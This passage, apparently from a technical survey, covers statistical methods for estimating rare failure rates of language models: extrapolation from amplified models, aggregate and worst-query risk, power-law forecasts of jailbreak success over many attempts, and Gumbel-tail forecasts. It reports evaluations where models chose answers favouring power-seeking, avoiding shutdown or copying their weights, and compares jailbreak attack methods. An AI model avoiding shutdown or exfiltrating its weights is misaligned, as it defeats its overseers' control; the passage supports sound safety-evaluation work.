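Suppose there are only two failing outputs. One has a probability of 0.06 that grows at 50% per unit of α, and the other has a probability of 0.02 that grows at 10%. The total probability is 0.08, and it grows at (0.03 + 0.002) / 0.08 = 40%. On average, three quarters of sampled failures will be the first output and one quarter the second, so their expected growth rate is also 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 10% = 40%.

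The growth rate of a single output is a sum over its tokens. Each token contributes its own d minus the average d of all the tokens that the amplified model could have written at that position:

d ln P_α(o) / dα = Σₜ [d(oₜ) − average of d at position t]

The program has already computed these numbers while generating the output. If α* is the measured point and s is the slope there, the estimate for any other α is

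R(α) ≈ R(α*) × exp((α − α*) × s)

In one test, 124 of 1,024 outputs at α* = 4.5 failed, a rate of 12%. If the slope were 1.5, the estimate for N would be 0.12 × exp(−5.5 × 1.5), or about 3 in 100,000. An error of 0.1 in the slope would change the estimate by a factor of 1.7.

### Where each estimate failed

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 failure rates of Qwen3-8B on coding tasks, some as low as a few in 100,000. ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of them. They also fitted lines to four points, as in Logit Path Extrapolation, using the same total number of judged outputs. On the 32 rates that both methods covered, the median error was a factor of 2.11 for the four-point line and 1.35 for ALE.

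An evaluator can also reweight the same batch of failures to get an importance-sampling estimate. On one-line tasks, where the failure takes a single form, reweighting worked about as well as extrapolation. On whole functions, both methods made some large errors. The table gives each estimate divided by the directly counted rate, so 1 is perfect. The last column gives the share of directly counted failures whose programs also appeared among the amplified model's failures.

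| Counted rate | Extrapolation | Reweighting | Failures also seen under amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.86 | 11 | 0% |
| 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
| 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.86 | 0.80 | 94% |

Reweighting underestimated the rate by a factor of 77 in the first row and 24 in the third, because the amplified model rarely wrote the programs that accounted for most of the true rate. In the second row, it overestimated the rate by a factor of 11 because one rare failure appeared with a large weight. Extrapolation gave an estimate about eight times too low in the third row and five times too high in the fourth.

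The good extrapolations in the first two rows deserve some caution. None of the counted failures appeared in the amplified batch, so the slope came from other programs, and the estimate was close only because the overall trend happened to continue. The second count also includes only five failures.

An evaluator can compare the two estimates without extra computation, and a large gap is a sign that at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are right. In the third row, the estimates are within a factor of three of each other, but both are far too low.

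Reweighting also tolerates stronger amplification than extrapolation does. If nearly every output fails, the rate can hardly rise, so the slope is close to zero and the line back to N is much too flat. When Reichherzer and colleagues calculated slopes at the points that best suited reweighting, the median error of extrapolation rose from a factor of 1.36 to 134. ALE therefore gives no estimate if more than half of the batch fails.

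All these tests used one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. ALE also needs a fine-tuning step that made the failure rarer, and the model's complete token probabilities before and after that step.

### Choosing a method

The table lists the methods for sampled outputs from this section and the previous ones, ordered by the access they need. The fourth column gives roughly the lowest rate at which researchers have checked each method against independent figures and found it usable. Most of these checks used small models or short outputs.

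| Method | Access needed | Main assumption | Lowest verified rate | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Samples | Outputs are independent | Any rate with enough hits | No hits |
| Weighted Ensemble, grouped by score | Samples, continuing a partial output | The score separates promising beginnings early | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | More spread than plain sampling |
| Random walks through whole outputs | Samples, continuing a partial output | Small edits can reach every form of the behaviour | 10⁻⁵ | No hits, though convergence checks pass |
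| Adding up next-token probabilities | Token probabilities | The event is the appearance of a chosen token | 10⁻⁹ | Cannot handle events that need a judge |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Token probabilities | The score predicts how an output will end | 10⁻⁵, with no gain over plain sampling | Copies crowd onto a few beginnings |
| Logit Path Extrapolation | Token probabilities of two models | The log rate follows a straight line | A few in 100,000 | The line bends, or its slope is slightly wrong |
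| Amplify, Locate, Estimate | Token probabilities before and after fine-tuning | The slope at one point holds all the way back | A few in 100,000 | The line bends, or the point is too close to saturation |
| Weighted Ensemble, grouped by activations | Weights | Similar activations lead to similar endings | 10⁻⁵ | Most hits share a few beginnings |
| Steering and reweighting | Weights | The steered model produces every common form | 10⁻⁴ | Too low when it misses a form |
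| Iterative Unalignment | Weights, and computation for training | The training score covers every form | 10⁻⁹ for single tokens | Too low when training concentrates on a few forms |

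## Combining per-query probabilities into figures for a distribution

After estimating p(x) for several hundred queries, an evaluator must combine the estimates into a figure that a developer can act on. The table gives six figures for queries x₁, …, xₙ from the query distribution. E and Pr denote averages and probabilities over that distribution.

| Figure | Formula | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
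| Average rate, μ | E[p(x)] | Which of two models fails less often on the same traffic |
| Expected number of failures | nμ | How many incidents to plan for |
| Aggregate risk | 1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ)) | Whether to release a model when one failure is too many |
| Worst-query risk | Largest of p(x₁), …, p(xₙ) | How well the most effective prompt would work if users shared it |
| Behaviour frequency | Pr[p(x) > τ], for a threshold τ | How many queries fail routinely and need fixing |
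| Share failing within k attempts | E[1 − (1 − p(x))^k] | How many retries to allow |

Researchers call the last figure pass@k when the behaviour is solving a task, and ASR@k (attack success rate) when it is a jailbreak. People often shorten ASR@k to "attack success rate", which leaves out the value of k. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticises a comparison between a jailbreak given 392 attempts at each prompt and another given only one. A prompt with p = 0.01 has a 98% chance of eliciting the behaviour at least once in 392 attempts, so the two success rates measure different things.

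Behaviour frequency and worst-query risk are closely linked. If a fraction f of queries have p(x) above τ, the chance that the worst of n independent queries is above τ is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

which is the formula that Angell and colleagues use. When n is much larger than the number of queries tested, f may be too small to measure, and the evaluator has to extrapolate.

A low worst-query risk doesn't imply a low aggregate risk. If 50,000 queries each have p = 0.0001, the aggregate risk is 99.3%. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that aggregate risk could be high even when no single query had a high elicitation probability.

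### Two populations with the same average rate

Models A and B in the first section had the same average rate but behaved differently when users repeated a query. To compare the other figures, we can use two populations, each with an average rate of 0.0001. In the even population, every query has p = 0.0001. In the concentrated population, one query in 10,000 always fails and the rest never do.

| Figure | Even | Concentrated |
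|---|---|---|
| Expected failures, 10,000 fresh queries answered once | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure among them | 63% | 63% |
| Worst-query risk among them | 0.0001 | 1 in 63% of draws, otherwise 0 |
| Behaviour frequency at a threshold of 0.5 | 0 | 0.01% |
| Share failing within 1,000 attempts per query | 9.5% | 0.01% |

If users make 1,000 attempts at each of 10,000 queries, the expected number of failures is 1,000 in both populations. Those failures involve about 950 different queries in the even population and, on average, a single query in the concentrated one.

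The 63% is the same for both because the expected aggregate risk of independent queries depends only on the average rate:

E[1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ))] = 1 − E[1 − p(x₁)] × … × E[1 − p(xₙ)] = 1 − (1 − μ)ⁿ

The first step uses independence, since the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. The second step holds because every query comes from the same distribution. The formula nμ for the expected number of failures holds even without independence, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

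The proof covers fresh, independent queries. In three common situations the spread of p(x) does matter.

Suppose a company runs the same 10,000 prompts every night. If each prompt has a 0.0001 probability of failing, each night has a 63% chance of at least one failure. If each prompt instead either always fails or never fails, there is a failure every night or never. For a fixed set of n prompts with a known average failure probability, 1 − (1 − average)ⁿ is only a lower limit on the probability of at least one failure. If one of the 10,000 prompts always fails and the rest never do, the average is 0.0001 but the probability of at least one failure is 100%.

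With retries, variation in p(x) has the opposite effect and lowers the share of queries that fail at least once. When μ is 0.0001, the share failing within 1,000 attempts is 9.5% if every query has the same p(x), and lower otherwise.

In the third situation, outputs share a cause. Suppose the 10,000 queries arrive as 100 groups of 100 identical copies. In the concentrated population, the chance of at least one failure falls from 63% to 1%, but when a query fails, all 100 copies fail together. Outputs can also share a cause in the software that serves the model. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) treats repeated answers as independent trials and warns that the resulting uncertainty estimates may be too optimistic if temporary serving faults or shared model state link the answers.

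### From exponential to power law

For a single query, the chance that k attempts all fail to elicit the output is (1 − p)^k, or about exp(−pk), which falls exponentially with k. But Hughes and colleagues (2024) found a much slower decline when they averaged across harmful prompts, changing each one at random until an attempt worked. The average success rate approached 100% along a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts divides the remaining gap by the same factor.

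*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) attributes the difference to the spread of p(x) across queries. After k attempts, nearly all queries with p(x) well above 1/k have failed at least once, and nearly all with p(x) well below 1/k have not. The share of queries without a failure is therefore close to the share with p(x) below about 1/k. If that share is proportional to a power of 1/k, the average curve is a power law, even though each query follows an exponential.

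The beta distribution is a convenient example. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), and its mean is α/(α + β). Averaging (1 − p)^k over it gives

share with no failure = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + k) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + k)] ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × k^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The approximation is for large k. The table uses α = 0.4 and β = 4, and compares the result with a population in which every query has the same p. Both populations have an average rate of 9.1%.

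| Attempts per query | No failure yet, beta distribution | No failure yet, same p for every query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 91% |
| 10 | 59% | 39% |
| 100 | 26% | 0.007% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰% |

For large k, each tenfold increase in attempts divides the values in the beta column by 10^0.4, or about 2.5. An evaluator who knew only the average rate and assumed the same p for every query would expect 100 attempts to elicit the output at least once for practically every query, but about a quarter of queries would still not have produced it.

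Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, at large k, the average follows a power law with exponent b if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). Queries that fail easily don't affect the exponent. In data on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts, they confirmed that the curve for each one was exponential. In the jailbreaking experiments, one model, Llama 3 8B, had a success rate that rose faster than the power law. The attack had succeeded against it on every prompt within the sampling budget, so there was no group of very resistant prompts to slow the average.

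### Predicting many attempts from few

Given the power law, a simple way to forecast the success rate at larger k is to measure it for small k, plot it on logarithmic axes, and extend a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, criticize this method because the plotted points all come from the same samples, so they aren't independent, and because some are much noisier than others. In their tests, the line often predicted success rates above 100%.

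A line can also fit perfectly at small values of k and still be wrong at larger ones. Suppose the share of queries with no failure after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.01/k^0.1. The first term dominates at small k and the second at large k. A line through the values at 10 and 100 attempts predicts that less than 0.04% of queries will still have no failure after 10,000 attempts, but the true share is 0.4%.

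Another simple method puts each query's observed rate, p̂ = hits / samples, into 1 − (1 − p̂)^k to predict the chance of at least one hit in k attempts. A query with no hits then has a predicted risk of zero for any k, so the forecast for the distribution can never exceed the share of queries that have already produced a hit.

Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a beta distribution to the hit counts. If p(x) has a beta distribution, the probability of s hits in b samples is

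C(b, s) × Be(s + α, b − s + β) / Be(α, β)

where C(b, s) is the number of ways to choose s samples from b, and Be is the beta function. The program finds the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. A query with no hits counts as evidence that its p is small, but not that it is zero. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, for instance, a query with no hits in 100 samples has an expected p of 0.4 / 104.4, or about 0.4%.

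Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the same fit, then start the forecast from the share they have measured. If U(k) is the share of queries with no failure in k attempts, then

U(N) ≈ U(n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose 30% of queries have no failure after 100 attempts and α is 0.4. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is 30% × 0.1^0.4, or about 12%. (Feng and colleagues say at one point that a small α means risk grows quickly with more attempts. Their formula gives the opposite.)

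The test covered 159 harmful requests, with three attacks, two models and two judges. Each attempt used a new attack prompt and a new answer, so p reflects the randomness in both. The method used 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests that would be broken within 1,000 attempts. Its average error across the 12 combinations was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the method that uses p̂ directly. However, nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, and the largest error was an estimate of 82.5% for a true share of 88.6%.

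The number of attempts can also change which attack looks more dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text succeeded less often on the first attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write jailbreaks, but had a higher success rate by 15 attempts. With one of the judges, random changes succeeded on 93% of requests within 1,000 attempts, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

For forecasts like these, most of the samples should go to the resistant queries. Kazdan and colleagues always sample next from the query with the fewest hits, breaking ties by choosing the least-sampled one. They also derive an ideal allocation for the simpler p̂ method, with samples in proportion to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)). This is largest at p = 1/(2k), which is 0.0005 for k = 1,000 attempts. A query with p = 0.01 needs almost no samples, because it is nearly certain to elicit the output within 1,000 attempts whether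 its p is 0.01 or 0.02.

All of these forecasts assume that p stays the same from one attempt to the next. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attackers who learn from each refusal. A beta distribution also implies that every query eventually elicits the output. If 20% of queries truly had p = 0, the real curve would level off at 80% while the forecast continued towards 100%. The evidence comes from fairly common behaviours. Kazdan and colleagues had 10,000 attempts per problem, so they could not check how the method handles probabilities below about 0.0001.

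### What noisy estimates do to each figure

Suppose 1,000 queries all have p = 0.001, and an evaluator samples 100 outputs for each. About 905 queries will have no hits, 91 will have one, and four or five will have two or more. The table shows what happens if the evaluator treats the observed rates as the true ones.

| Figure | True value | Typical result from observed rates |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 0.001 | 0.001 |
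| Aggregate risk, each query answered once | 63% | 63% |
| Worst-query risk | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Behaviour frequency at a threshold of 0.005 | 0 | 9.5% |
| Share failing within 1,000 attempts | 63% | 9.5% |

The average rate is right because the queries estimated at zero balance those estimated at 0.01 or 0.02. The aggregate risk is nearly right too, since for small probabilities it depends almost entirely on their sum. The other three figures depend on how p varies between queries, and the observed rates vary far more than the true ones.

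The estimate of worst-query risk is too high because the query with the most hits usually got more than its true probability predicts, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. In this example, the top estimate is exactly 0.02 in 85% of tests and higher in 14%. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in rankings of language models in *SOTA or Luck?*. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, they estimate that the two leading models' score of 79.2% is 0.9 points too high. To check their corrections, they ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. Without a correction, the top score was off by an average of 2.4 points across the benchmarks.

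The same split works for queries. An evaluator can pick the five queries with the most hits and draw 10,000 new outputs for each, ignoring the old ones. In the example, each query would produce about ten hits, giving the correct rate of 0.001. The new estimates are unbiased for those five queries, but some other query may be worse, so this method is better for detecting false alarms than for setting an upper limit on worst-query risk.

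Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities is another error, and a tempting one when the probabilities span many orders of magnitude. If two queries have p = 0.001 and p = 10⁻¹², their average is 0.0005. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean, about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is about 16,000 times too low. If either probability were zero, the geometric mean would be zero.

Jones and colleagues computed the geometric mean over ten questions about the same trait, such as power-seeking, as one measure of how strongly a system prompt encouraged that trait. It is high only if the misaligned answer is fairly likely on all ten. But the geometric mean can't replace the average rate in nμ, because the number of failures depends on the ordinary average.

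### Carrying uncertainty from queries to the total

The uncertainty of an average rate depends on whether it describes the tested queries or the distribution they came from. In the earlier example of 100 queries, one had p = 0.9, one had p = 0.3 and the other 98 had p = 0.001, for an average of 1.3%. With 1,000 outputs per query, the standard error is

√(Σ p(1 − p) / 1,000) / 100 = 0.02%

as a measure of those 100 queries. As a measure of the distribution, the standard error is the standard deviation of the 100 rates divided by √100, which is 0.9%. Nearly all of that comes from two queries.

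Treating all 100,000 outputs as independent gives a standard error of 0.04%, about 26 times too small for the distribution. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) warns against pooling answers this way and recommends computing the standard error from one average per question. Treating related questions as independent can also make the standard error too small. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

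An evaluator can use simulation to estimate worst-query risk and behaviour frequency, which have no such simple formula. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* starts with a beta prior for each query and updates it with the observed hits. The program then draws a value of p for each query from its updated distribution, computes the figure of interest, and repeats this 10,000 times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the figure is. On 27 web-research questions, an agent passed 17 in a single run, but the most likely number it would pass more than 90% of the time was six. On 100 harmful prompts, there was a 90% probability that the model refused at least one of them less than 2% of the time.

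This method can fail badly for rare behaviours if the prior is too broad. The uniform prior, a common choice, treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) uses it for groups of similar prompts. Under this prior, a query with no hits in 100 samples has an expected p of 1/102, or about 1%. For 1,000 such queries, each answered once, the simulation would predict between 9.2 and 10.4 hits with 95% probability. But these queries had no hits in 100,000 samples altogether, so the rule of three puts the upper limit at 0.03 hits. The prediction is more than 300 times too high, and its narrow interval makes it look precise.

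Fitting the prior to the hit counts of all the queries together, as Kazdan and colleagues do, largely avoids this. It also pulls the highest estimates towards the rest, which reduces the winner's curse. If there are no hits, the counts can't determine the shape of the prior, and the rule of three for the total is safer.

The forecasts for repeated attempts also need intervals. Feng and colleagues calculate them by putting the upper and lower limits for α into their formula. For example, if 30% of queries have not produced the output after 100 attempts, and α is 0.4 with a standard error of 0.05, the formula predicts that 12% will still not have produced it after 1,000 attempts, with a range from about 10% to 15%. This range is too narrow for a forecast about new queries because it treats the measured 30% as exact.

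When an overall rate combines several kinds of use, the share of each kind is also uncertain. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) computes a weighted sum of the rates in different domains and allows the weights to be probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of coding queries and 0.001% of all others. If coding makes up between 10% and 30% of use, the average rate is between 0.011% and 0.031%, a nearly threefold range even though both failure rates are known exactly.

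## Forecasting from a small evaluation to a large deployment

A developer who has estimated p(x) for 1,000 queries knows the highest estimate among them. A deployment may bring a million more queries, and some of those will probably have a higher p(x) than any in the test. Jones and colleagues proposed estimating how much higher by extending the trend in the highest elicitation probabilities from the test. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after a distribution from the statistics of extreme values.

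### Fitting a line to the ten highest scores

The method has four steps:

1. Estimate p for each of m test queries and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
2. Rank the scores and estimate what share of all queries would score at least as high as each one. For the highest of 1,000 scores the share is about 1/1,000, for the second highest 2/1,000, and so on.
3. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores by least squares: log S = aψ + b, where S is the share.
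4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of deployment queries, and convert the score back to a probability.

Putting S = 1/n into the line gives −log n = aψ + b, and therefore

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The forecast is p = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))). (The paper prints this formula with −b instead of +b, which is a slip. In the example below, the printed version would give 98.6% for a query whose measured probability is one in a million.)

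Suppose one query in 100 has p of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has p of at least 10⁻⁴. The scores are −2.63 and −2.22, so a is −5.68 and b is −19.5. We can also extrapolate without a and b, because a straight line in ψ means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies log p by the same factor. Here the exponent goes from −6 to −4, so the factor is two thirds.

| Queries | Power of ten | Forecast of worst-query risk |
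|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | −4 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | −1.19 | 6.5% |

Extending a straight line in log p instead of the score ψ would give a probability of 1% at 10,000 queries, 100% at 100,000 and an impossible 10,000% at a million. Using ψ avoids this because no value of ψ corresponds to a probability above 100%.

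The worst-query risk among n random queries has a 63% chance of exceeding the forecast, because on average one query in n has a risk above it. Even if the line in the example were exactly right, the worst-query risk among 100,000 queries would vary by chance, falling between 0.7% and 8.8% in nine out of ten deployments.

### Why the tail might be straight

Extreme value theory describes the highest values in large samples. Its central theorem is that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, approaches one of three types of distribution, including the Gumbel distribution. In the Gumbel distribution's upper tail, each fixed increase in the score divides the share of queries above that score by the same factor. If one query in 100 scores above 3 and one in 1,000 above 4, then one in 10,000 scores above 5. The logarithm of the share therefore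 falls in a straight line as the score rises.

The theorem does not determine which of the three types applies to ψ. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of computation. The loss is −log p for the correct text, and training and trying more queries are both kinds of search, so −log p for the best query might follow the same pattern. This analogy gives a reason to try a straight-line fit but does not prove that the relationship is linear.

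The theorem also doesn't establish how far into the tail the line begins. The maximum of normally distributed scores approaches a Gumbel distribution, but the logarithm of a normal tail keeps bending downwards. In the example, a normal curve through the two measured points gives 0.7% at 100,000 queries and 2.2% at a million, less than half of what the line gives. The curve and the line both pass through those points, so the two measurements cannot distinguish between them.

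### Other figures from the same line

Behaviour frequency is the share of queries with p above a threshold. To forecast it, the evaluator converts the threshold to a score and finds the share of queries corresponding to that score. In the example, one query in 2.6 million has p above 0.1.

A simulation estimates aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one answer. The program draws a random rank for each deployment query. If the rank is within the range the evaluation covered, the program uses a measured probability. Otherwise, it uses a probability extrapolated from the line. In the example, the aggregate risk is about 12% for 100,000 queries and 73% for a million. About nine tenths of the expected failures come from queries rarer than one in 1,000, so this forecast depends almost entirely on the extrapolated part of the line.

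Jones and colleagues also suggest updating the line during deployment to forecast how much longer the risk will stay low. In the example, the worst-query risk would reach 1% after about 51,000 queries.

### Tests on requests for dangerous information

The main experiments covered ten chemical and nine biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. For worst-query risk, Jones and colleagues measured p for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They divided the queries into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and compared each forecast with the highest p in its deployment set.

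The log-normal method, used for comparison, fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the evaluation set. Its name reflects that this makes −log p log-normal. The method extrapolates from typical queries rather than the worst ones.

The table gives the average absolute error in powers of ten, with the equivalent factor in brackets.

| Forecast | Target | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
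| Worst-query risk | One exact sentence | 1.67 (47 times) | 2.37 (235 times) |
| Behaviour frequency | A keyword after a given beginning | 0.80 (6 times) | 3.66 (4,500 times) |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | One exact sentence | 1.29 (19 times) | 2.52 (330 times) |

The Gumbel-tail method is clearly more accurate than the log-normal method, but its average error is still large, at a factor of 47. Increasing the number of evaluation queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced its average error for worst-query risk from a factor of about 105 to 22, but barely changed the log-normal method's error.

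Worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. To produce the overall average error, the other 28% must have been off by more than three powers of ten on average, even if every forecast in the 72% was off by a full factor of ten. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten, which is the figure Jones and colleagues quote in their summary for general readers.

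The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the log-normal forecasts 72%. Jones and colleagues say an unbiased method would be too low half the time, but a perfectly accurate line would be too low 63% of the time, as explained above. The Gumbel-tail forecasts therefore tend to overestimate, which is better than underestimating in a safety test.

The forecasts of behaviour frequency used thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and covered only cases where the true share was below one in m, the number of evaluation queries, and so too small for the evaluation set to measure reliably. As the evaluation set grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, the Gumbel-tail error fell from 0.84 to 0.76 powers of ten, while the log-normal error rose from 3.3 to 4.0. More data improved the log-normal method's fit to typical queries but not to the tail.

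Averaging the Gumbel-tail forecasts from many evaluation sets cut their error from 0.80 to 0.38 orders of magnitude. About half of the error therefore came from which queries happened to be in each set, and a developer with only one set can't reduce that part by averaging.

The aggregate-risk tests went up to 500,000 deployment queries, but Jones and colleagues drew them with replacement from the same 100,000. The tests therefore can't show whether the linear trend would continue with more than 100,000 distinct queries.

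### A smaller test with sampled outputs

Jones and colleagues ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku to cover other wordings of the same information. They sampled whole outputs and counted those that contained a keyword. A query with no matching outputs has an estimated p of zero and a score of minus infinity, so fitting the line requires at least ten queries with a matching output. The evaluation sets again had 100 to 1,000 queries, but the deployment sets had at most 10,000.

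The average error for worst-query risk was 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest p in the evaluation set as the forecast gave an error of 0.47, a factor of three. (The average absolute error in the probability itself is 0.172 in the main text and 0.12 in the appendix.) The probabilities were much higher than in the main experiments, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale, so the much smaller errors don't necessarily mean the forecasts were better. For example, if the highest p in the evaluation set is 0.3, a forecast at least that high can be too low by at most a factor of 3.3, because a probability can't exceed 1.

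In some cases, no query in the evaluation set had p above 0.5, but one in the deployment set did. The method forecast a value above 0.5 in 75% of these cases. That figure includes only deployments that crossed the threshold, so it doesn't measure how often the method raised false alarms.

### Power-seeking and related choices

Jones and colleagues next tested ordinary uses, replacing the adversarial queries with the 100,000 system prompts described earlier. The prompts combined 21 fields of work, 15 tones and several levels of detail. The two-choice questions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet included 41 about seeking power, 33 about avoiding shutdown and 33 about copying its weights or other important information elsewhere.

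The Gumbel-tail method's average error in forecasting the highest probability of a misaligned answer was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. In the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the evaluation set had raised the probability of the misaligned answer above 0.5, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, a smaller gap. When the score combined ten questions about the same trait, the methods did about equally well, with errors of 0.07 for the Gumbel-tail and 0.06 for the log-normal.

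The gap between the two methods was much larger for behaviour frequency, which here means the share of system prompts that would make the model choose the misaligned action. Gumbel-tail forecasts were off by an average of 1.05 orders of magnitude (a factor of 11), and log-normal forecasts by 4.10 (a factor of more than 12,000). The normal curve only modestly underestimated the highest probabilities, but even a modest error there can make the estimated share above a threshold far too small.

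### Choosing which model should write the attacks

A red team, which looks for a model's weaknesses before attackers do, can use the forecasts to decide how to allocate its compute. Jones and colleagues imagined a team that could generate queries with Claude 3.5 Haiku or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they assumed to cost 10 to 100 times as much per query. The team tries 100 to 1,000 queries from each model, forecasts the worst-query risk it would find by using its full budget on that model, and chooses the model with the higher forecast.

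The forecasts picked the right model in 63% of 223 settings. Always picking the model that was more often the correct choice would have been right in 54%, or about 20 fewer settings. When the true results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

The overestimates grew as the forecasts extrapolated further. The budget covers many more queries from Haiku than from Sonnet, so Haiku's forecast extrapolates further and the error probably favours Haiku.

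### Using the measured share without a tail model

Angell and colleagues forecast the risk from unseen queries using the share f of tested queries with p above a threshold, without fitting a tail. They put f into the formula from the previous section, 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, to get the chance that at least one of n new queries will exceed the threshold.

This was tested with rewordings of harmful requests. The language model Grok-3 wrote 25 versions of each of 309 requests, 7,725 in total, and importance sampling gave an estimate of p for each version. A random 30%, about 2,300 queries, formed the evaluation set, and the rest formed the deployment set. The forecasts matched the deployment set closely at different thresholds.

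This is a fairly easy test. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, so little extrapolation was needed. The split also divided up individual rewordings rather than whole requests, so almost every request had versions in both sets. The chance that all 25 versions of a given request landed in the deployment set is 0.7²⁵, or about 1 in 7,500. The result therefore shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but not whether it can predict the effect of new requests. Keeping all versions of each request in the same set would test that.

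If no tested query exceeds the threshold, f is zero and so is the forecast:

1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ = 0

This is true for any n. By the rule of three, finding no queries above the threshold among 2,300 is compatible with a true share of up to 0.13%. At that share, a deployment of 10,000 queries would almost certainly include at least one.

A tail model can estimate the share of queries above a threshold when none in the evaluation exceed it. In the earlier example, the highest p among 1,000 queries is around 0.0001, so the measured share above 0.1 is zero. Extending the line gives an estimated share of one in 2.6 million. Putting that into the formula gives a 32% chance that at least one of a million queries will have p above 0.1.

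When several tested queries exceed the threshold, using the measured share is safer because it requires no assumption about the tail and comes with a confidence interval. If five of 2,300 queries exceed the threshold, the estimated chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries will exceed it is 89%, with a confidence interval of about 51% to 99%.

Angell and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by using their estimates of p in place of the single-sentence proxy, but they did not test this.

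### How much ten points can determine

The highest score in an evaluation set depends heavily on luck. Even if the line in the example were exactly right, the highest p among 1,000 queries would fall between 0.0014% and 0.43% in nine evaluations out of ten. The next table shows how the forecast changes if the 1-in-1,000 value is halved or doubled and the 1-in-100 value stays the same. A line through ten points is less sensitive to any one of them, but its slope is still uncertain.

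| Value at 1,000 queries | Forecast at 100,000 | At 1 million | At 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 0.6% | 2.6% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 1.7% | 6.5% | 45% |
| 0.02% | 3.9% | 14% | 63% |

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) calculates the error that chance alone causes when the tail is perfectly straight. With 44 evaluation queries and 891 deployment queries, the typical error is equivalent to misjudging the size of the deployment by a factor of 25, which is more than the 20-fold increase from evaluation to deployment.

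They also found that the ten-point fit tends to give forecasts that are too high. The method treats the highest of m scores as a 1-in-m event. The true share of queries that score at least that high varies from sample to sample, and its average on a logarithmic scale is closer to 1 in 1.8m. The fitted line is therefore too steep, and fitting the shares to the scores, instead of the scores to the shares, makes it steeper still. When the deployment is 100 times the size of the evaluation, the average forecast is about right for a deployment 4.6 times as large. This may explain why the forecasts of Jones and colleagues were too low only a third of the time.

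An evaluator can remove the bias by reading the line at a smaller number of queries, about half as many in the case of 44 and 891. But this lowers the mean squared error by only 30%. Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that the best possible forecast from ten scores would lower it by about half. Using more than ten scores reduces the noise but includes queries further from the tail, where the line may not fit.

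Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals and list them as future work. A developer can roughly estimate the error by forecasting from a random tenth of the evaluation set to the rest, then repeating with other random tenths. This tests only a ninefold extrapolation.

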